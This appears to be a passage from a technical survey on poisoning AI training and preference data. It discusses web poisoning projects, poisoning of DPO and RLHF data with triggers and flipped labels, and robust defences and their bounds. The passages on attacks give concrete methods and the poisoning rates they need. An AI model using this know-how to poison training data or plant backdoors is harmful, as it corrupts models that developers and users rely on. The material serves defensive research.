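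Other attempts come from people who oppose AI. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that asks website owners to serve faulty code and text to AI companies' crawlers. The owners forward a crawler's request to a central service, which generates new text each time. One developer therefore controls what many independently owned sites supply, and can change it on all of them at once.

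In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of Poison Fountain and two crawler traps, which generate endless pages of nonsense to waste a crawler's time. Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from the three in the first half of 2026. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, all from its developer's own site. The researchers also searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public training dataset, and found one page from a crawler trap. The crawls that supplied those documents had stored 36 of that trap's pages, and FineWeb's filters keep only about 3 percent of such pages.

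Poison Fountain's code is much harder to filter out than the traps' nonsense. Zhang and colleagues ran the code through a standard set of filters for training data, which test whether code is well formed but not whether it works. The filters passed 93.6 percent of the poisoned code, compared with 95.0 percent of ordinary code from GitHub. People who checked a sample of the poisoned code found errors in two thirds of it.

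A group of real people can also coordinate. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit forum with 46,000 followers, whose members post false claims for AI systems to pick up. They got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This again shows an effect on search, not on training. But removing fake accounts would not stop such a group, because its members may all be using genuine accounts.

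None of these counts gives an upper limit on ε, since they include only attempts that somebody noticed. A developer could instead estimate how many domains an attacker can afford. Suppose a corpus covers ten million domains and a new domain costs $10 a year. An attacker with $1 million could then hold 100,000 domains for a year, or about 1 percent of the total. This estimate works only if the developer separates comments from the pages they appear on, treats free subdomains as part of the parent site, and checks whether domains have changed owners. It still leaves out volunteers and honest people who copy poisoned text.

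### When most sources are poisoned

In a small language or on an obscure subject, attackers might supply most of the text. Suppose 100 sites discuss relief valves, and only 30 are honest. The attackers can split 60 of their 70 sites into two groups of 30, each as consistent as the honest group but giving advice that differs from the other two groups. The developer then sees three equally plausible groups and has no way to tell from the data alone which is honest.

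More generally, *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) explains that if a fraction γ of the sources is honest, the data can contain about 1/γ such groups. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) therefore studies a weaker goal called list-decodable learning, in which the algorithm returns a short list of answers and guarantees only that at least one is close to the truth. This is possible because data that pull the result too far in some direction look different from the rest, so the algorithm can separate them into their own group.

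A small amount of trusted data is then enough to pick the right answer from the list. Suppose each candidate is a model, and the best one's error rate is at least 10 percentage points lower than the others'. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,000 checked examples are enough to identify the best of four candidates with 95 percent confidence, and about 1,700 are enough for a hundred. These numbers don't depend on how many parameters the models have. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019) uses a trusted reference dataset directly during training, and in its experiments a relatively small one was enough even when more than half of the other data were corrupt or useless.

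With this approach, a language-model developer must guess a lower limit on the honest share of sources instead of an upper limit on the poisoned share, which may be easier to defend. If only 1 percent of sources are honest, the list may have around a hundred entries. Training a hundred models is feasible for a small fine-tuning dataset but not for pretraining at full scale.

The trusted data must also cover every subject where attackers might be the majority. A thousand checked examples on general heating questions would not show which model is right about relief valves. If there were 10,000 such subjects and each needed a thousand checked examples, the developer would need about ten million, all from people whose identity and knowledge someone had verified. Trusted data would help against a backdoor only if they contained the trigger.

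## Preference data: fewer dimensions, known raters, real disagreement

Preference data look like an easier case than the web. A company that hires raters can check their identities, which makes it hard for one person to pose as a thousand, and it can record who supplied each comparison. The quantity to estimate can also have fewer dimensions, since a reward model may be a weighted sum of a few hundred features of an answer. With 384 features and 1 percent of comparisons corrupt, a spectral filter needs on the order of d/ε = 38,400 comparisons under the weakest of the assumptions discussed earlier. Open preference datasets are several times that size.

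The sampling error is larger if each rater counts as one unit. With 1,000 raters whose preferences vary about equally along every feature, for example, it is of order √(384/1,000), or about 0.6, compared with a corruption error of about 0.1.

### From comparisons to a reward

Most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer y has a reward r(y), and a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability

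1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

If "replace the valve" has a reward of 2 and "tighten the valve" has a reward of 1, raters prefer the first about 73 percent of the time. The developer fits a reward model by finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. Reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called PPO, then trains the language model to give answers with high rewards, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The best possible result gives each answer a probability proportional to

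(original probability of y) × e^(r(y)/β).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model by solving this formula for the reward. The reward of an answer equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its original one, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The constant cancels when we compare two answers, so the developer can put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the language model directly to the comparisons.

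DPO is simpler, but it brings back the large number of dimensions because the developer estimates the language model's own parameters. It can also change the model a lot. With β = 0.1, a common setting, matching a 73 percent preference requires changing the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

### How coverage limits the bounds

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) proved bounds for an attacker who sees all the comparisons and then changes both the answers and the labels in a fraction ε of them. The rewards must be linear, meaning r(y) is a weighted sum of known features. The simplest algorithm in the paper first rescales the features and runs a spectral filter on them. It then alternates between fitting the weights and setting aside the fraction ε of comparisons that the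 current weights make least likely. Finally, it trains the model on the resulting rewards with a robust reinforcement-learning method.

The error depends on coverage, which measures how much the data reveal about each feature. The data have full coverage if the difference between the two answers' features, taken across comparisons, has a variance of at least ξ in every direction. The error is then almost proportional to ε/ξ. If the data cover only the behaviour of a good model, the error is of order √ε.

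*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends both results to several agents with different preferences. The error is now the sum of what each agent could gain by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs. It is again almost linear in ε under full coverage, and of order √ε if the data cover one equilibrium (a state in which no agent would gain by changing alone) and every change that a single agent could make to it. Both bounds grow in proportion to the number of agents.

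A real dataset can easily lack full coverage. Suppose one comparison in 1,000 concerns relief valves, so the variance in that direction is about 0.001. If 1 percent of comparisons are corrupt, ε/ξ is 10, so the attacker can supply ten times as many comparisons about relief valves as the honest raters did. Comparisons may also pair two answers from the same model, which differ in only a few ways. If both answers always recommend calling an engineer, no number of comparisons will show how much raters value that advice. Honest comparisons also provide no coverage of a trigger phrase that the attacker invented.

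The "almost linear" rate is also less of an improvement than it sounds. The exact rate is ε × e^√(ln(1/ε)), which is 0.086 at ε = 1 percent, hardly better than √ε = 0.1. It has a clear advantage only when corruption is rarer, such as at ε = 0.01 percent, where the two rates are 0.002 and 0.01.

The bounds also depend on the number of features. The table shows Mandal and colleagues' bounds for single answers with ε = 1 percent, calculated by setting all unspecified constants to 1 and assuming the best coverage that features of length 1 allow.

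| Features | Largest possible difference in reward | Bound with full coverage | Bound with weaker coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| 384 | 39 | 170 | 750 |

The bound under full coverage is informative with ten features. With 384, both bounds exceed the largest possible error, so they guarantee nothing unless the true constants are much smaller than 1.

A bound from September 2026 counts flipped labels instead of using a fraction. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a model that learns while it collects K comparisons, of which an attacker flips at most C after seeing the honest labels. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons along poorly explored directions, where a false label does the most harm. The total loss compared with the best behaviour is of order

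(d/κ) × √(K/α) + dC/(κα),

where d is the number of features and κ is the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve over the possible rewards. α is the share of outcomes the developer cares about, so α = 1 means the average outcome and α = 0.05 means the worst 5 percent. The second term is the cost of the attack, which is twenty times as high for the worst 5 percent as for the average.

When α = 1, the attack adds dC/(κK) to the bound on average loss per comparison over K comparisons. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, κ is about 0.2 and the worst possible loss per comparison is 2. With 384 features and 1 percent of labels flipped, the bound is about 19. It becomes informative only when the attacker flips fewer than about one label in 1,000, and the first term then requires about 900,000 comparisons. With ten features and 1 percent of labels flipped, the attack adds only 0.5.

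### How many comparisons an attacker needs

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) poisoned a set of 42,537 comparisons that Anthropic had published for training harmless models. In some of the comparisons, they added a trigger to the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They chose these comparisons either at random or by training a clean model and picking the ones where it favoured the preferred answer most strongly. They then used GPT-4 to rate the harmfulness of a poisoned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

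| Share of comparisons poisoned | Picked at random | Picked using a clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5% | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 4% | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 4.3 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that DPO is easier to poison than PPO, because poisoning 0.5 percent of the data, or about 212 comparisons, was enough for DPO, while PPO needed at least 4 percent in earlier experiments by Rando and Tramèr. Much of the difference is due to how the attacker picks comparisons, since DPO also needed about 4 percent when they were picked at random. But in the PPO experiments, picking the comparisons with the largest difference in reward did not help the attacker, so DPO may still be easier to poison.

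One rater could supply 212 comparisons, so knowing who the raters are doesn't rule out the attack. The developer can make it harder by assigning comparisons at random, so that a malicious rater can't choose the most damaging ones, and by writing the prompts, so that the rater can't add a trigger. Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison about 25 percent of the data even when they chose the comparisons carefully. To find the most damaging comparisons, the attacker also needs a clean model similar to the one under attack. The most damaging 0.5 percent for Mistral and for Gemma overlapped by 22 percent, and those for Llama 2 overlapped with neither.

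Filters did not help much. Poisoned examples often stand out in the last layer's representations in image classifiers, but the poisoned comparisons did not, nor did they form clusters in the gradients. Removing the comparisons that the model fitted worst left most of the poison in. Removing the 10 percent that it fitted best caught about 60 percent of the carefully chosen poison but did poorly against random poison.

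### When honest data resist an attack

An attacker may want to control a model's behaviour on all prompts, whether or not they contain a trigger. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many comparisons an attacker must add to an honest dataset to produce a chosen model. Their theory assumes that rewards are linear or, for DPO, that the model is log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of each answer's probability is a weighted sum of features plus a constant. It also assumes that the attacker can write a pair of answers with any desired difference in features, which may be impossible in real text.

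The number of comparisons that their attacks use grows in proportion to the size of the honest dataset. This is an upper limit on what an attacker needs, so it doesn't prove that a small attack must fail. Their lower limit for DPO is

(λ/0.28) × (distance from the original model to the target)² − (number of honest comparisons),

apart from rounding and a small tolerance, where λ is the strength of a penalty on moving the parameters. If λ is 1 and the distance is 10, the attacker needs about 360 comparisons when there are no honest ones. Once there are 360 honest ones, the formula guarantees nothing. Nika and colleagues also find that DPO resists distant targets better than reinforcement learning does, but this comparison uses the same lower limit, so it too is informative only for small datasets or very distant targets.

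*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives a more useful lower limit for flipped labels. Let v be the difference in features between the preferred and rejected answers, and let p be the probability that the current model gives to the recorded choice. In a log-linear model, the comparison's gradient is β(1 − p)v. Flipping the label makes it −βpv, so the change is −βv, whatever p is. An attacker can therefore calculate each flip's effect before training starts. Finding the smallest set of flips that produces a chosen model is still computationally hard in general.

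Features have length at most 1, so v has length at most 2 and each flip changes the total gradient by at most 2β. If the honest data pull the model away from the attacker's target with a total gradient of length g, the attacker needs at least g/(2β) flips. Suppose 260,000 comparisons have an average gradient of length 0.001 at the target, so g is 260. With β = 0.1, the attacker needs at least 1,300 flips, or 0.5 percent of the data. If the developer doubles the honest dataset, the attacker needs twice as many flips.

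So the poisoned fraction matters when honest data counteract the attack. When they don't, as with a backdoor, only the penalty for moving away from the original model limits the attack, and that penalty doesn't grow with the dataset. This may be why attacks with triggers needed so much less poisoned data in the experiments of Pathmanathan and colleagues. An attacker who can only flip labels can't plant a trigger that appears in none of the prompts.

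### A defence that removes the most influential comparisons

In October 2026 the same researchers proposed a defence against flips, called Trim-K, in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). For each comparison, Trim-K calculates how much a flip could change the gradient, which is β times the length of v. It then removes the K comparisons with the largest values, without trying to identify which ones were flipped. K is the developer's upper limit on the number of flips.

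The theory for Trim-K limits how far any K flipped labels can move the average gradient, and through it the finished model. But its explicit limit is never better than the one for DPO without a defence. Suppose flipping a label can change that comparison's gradient by up to 0.2, and the attacker flips 1 percent of the labels. The flips can then move the average gradient by at most 0.002 in ordinary DPO. The explicit limit for Trim-K is 0.006, because it adds the error from discarding honest comparisons. Trim-K can still help if a few comparisons have far more influence than the rest and removing them hardly changes the honest gradient.

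In one test, the researchers flipped 30 percent of 160,000 comparisons, which they call a severe stress test. They measured the distance between the poisoned and clean models by how much their answer probabilities differed. When they flipped the most influential comparisons, Trim-K reduced this distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Against their own targeted attack, adding Trim-K to a penalty on parameter changes reduced it only from 0.130 to 0.118. With smaller attacks, the loss of honest data sometimes did more harm than the flips.

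Many other robust methods for preference training assume random mistakes, which are much easier to handle. Suppose 20 of 1,000 comparisons concern relief valves. If 2 percent of all labels are wrong at random, we would expect fewer than one of those 20 to be wrong, but an attacker who chooses which 2 percent of the labels to corrupt can reverse all 20. The bounds discussed here cover corruption chosen by an attacker, with the following limits.

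| Bound | What the attacker can choose | What the developer must know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | Answers and labels in a fraction ε of comparisons | Linear rewards, ε, coverage |
| Nika and colleagues (2026) | The same, with several agents | Linear rewards, ε, coverage |
| Ni and Lai | C labels, after seeing the honest ones | Linear rewards, an upper limit on C |
| Yang and colleagues (Trim-K) | Any K labels | A log-linear model, an upper limit on K |

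All four count comparisons, so a developer worried about malicious raters has to multiply the number of such raters by the number of comparisons each supplies. The certificates from a vote among models do not require linear rewards, but they cover only the output for particular prompts.

### Ten raters, two of them malicious

These theorems also assume that honest comparisons come from one set of rewards, or one set per agent. Real raters disagree for legitimate reasons, so a robust rule may again discount a minority along with the attackers.

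Suppose ten raters score how much adding instructions for steam systems improves an answer about heating. Six honest raters don't have steam heating and find the extra text a slight nuisance, so they give it −1. Two honest raters have steam heating and give it +4. The honest raters' average is (−6 + 8)/8 = 0.25, so the instructions do more good than harm overall. The other two raters are malicious and can give any score from −5 to 5.

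| Rule | Eight honest raters alone | Attackers both give −5 | Attackers both give +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.25 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Average without the two highest and two lowest scores | −1 | −1 | 0.67 |
| Median | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Regularised median, L = 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

The median is the only rule whose result the attackers can't change, but it gives no weight to the scores of the two raters with steam heating. It would return −1 even if they gave the instructions a score of 1,000. The average gives their scores full weight, but the attackers can change its sign. The fixed scale is also a defence because it limits how far each rater can move the average, much like a limit on the length of each gradient.

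The regularised median comes from *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022), which Hoang co-wrote as a member of the Tournesol Association. It picks the value z that minimises

z²/(2L) + the sum of the distances from z to each score.

The first term pulls the result towards zero, and no rater can change the result by more than L. This is most useful when few people have scored something. If only the two malicious raters score an obscure subject, and both give it +5, the average and the median are both 5, while the regularised median is 0.2. However, a few honest raters have just as little influence.

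The voting paper by Allouah and colleagues also gives a rule that returns the exact average when enough people have scored a question. With L = 0.1 and scores between −5 and 5, 400 people are enough. A minority with strong views then counts in full. But if a fifth of the 400 are malicious, the result can again be anywhere from −0.8 to 1.2.

### Raters who exaggerate

Even honest raters may have a reason to misreport. If the developer averages the scores, raters with steam heating gain by giving 5 instead of 4, and the others gain by giving −5 instead of −1. If all eight honest raters do this, the average is −2.5, which no longer reflects the minority's stronger preference.

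Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a method strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. They show that one dishonest rater can make a method that maximises average reward fail almost completely. The rater claims to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody but happens to accompany the answer the rater wants. Other raters' preferences don't counteract the claim, just as honest text doesn't counteract a backdoor.

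They also prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward for k raters. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite answer worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all ten share a second choice worth 0.99 to each, or 9.9 in total. By a classic theorem about voting, a strategyproof rule must in general follow one fixed rater, choose between two fixed answers, or pick at random among such rules. Following one rater gives a total of about 1.

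Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the model can adjust every feature of its answers independently, which is unrealistic for features such as brevity and detail. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and allows for uncertainty by choosing the behaviour with the best worst-case reward. Raters then gain little by misreporting. With k raters, d features and n comparisons per rater, the loss compared with the best average reward is of order

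√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

where the second term also depends on coverage. With ten raters and ten features, bringing that term below 0.1 takes about 100,000 comparisons from each rater.

The first term is also too optimistic when opinions are lopsided. It relies on the median approaching the average as the number of raters grows, but the proof assumes only that extreme opinions are rare, which isn't enough to guarantee this. In the steam-heating example, with three quarters of honest raters at −1 and a quarter at +4, the median is −1 and the average is 0.25, even with a million raters. The result holds if opinions are spread evenly on both sides of the average, but a minority with strong preferences violates that condition.

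### From reward error to behaviour

Suppose a developer does obtain a bound on the reward error. If the error is at most Δ for every possible answer, the bound also limits the model's behaviour. The formula for the best model shows that the error can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most

e^(2Δ/β).

With Δ = 0.1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 7.4, so a harmful answer that started with a probability of one in a million stays below eight in a million. The limit applies to rare prompts as well as common ones. A linear reward with full coverage can provide such a bound because a small error in the weights means a small error for every answer. A trigger also can't add a direction that the data don't cover.

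A small average error gives no such protection. Suppose a reward model is correct except for one harmful answer, whose original probability is 0.0001 and whose reward is 10 too high. The average error is only 0.001. But the error multiplies that answer's weight in training by e^(10/β), so if the rewards are otherwise equal, its probability rises to 69 percent with β = 1 and to almost 100 percent with β = 0.1. Training favors the answers with the highest estimated rewards, including those whose rewards are too high by mistake.

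When coverage is incomplete, Mandal and colleagues consider every set of rewards consistent with the data and choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable one. A model trained this way avoids answers that might be good but for which the data provide little evidence. Ordinary preference training doesn't include this safeguard. The method also needs a reliable range of possible rewards, and Nika and colleagues noted in 2026 that they knew of no corruption-robust way to estimate reward functions much more general than linear ones. Most reward models for language models are neural networks.

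A developer with a neural reward model can still raise β. In the example above, β = 5 keeps the probability of the harmful answer at about 0.07 percent. But at that setting, a reward difference of 1 between two answers changes the ratio of their probabilities by only 22 percent, so the model also learns much less from honest raters.
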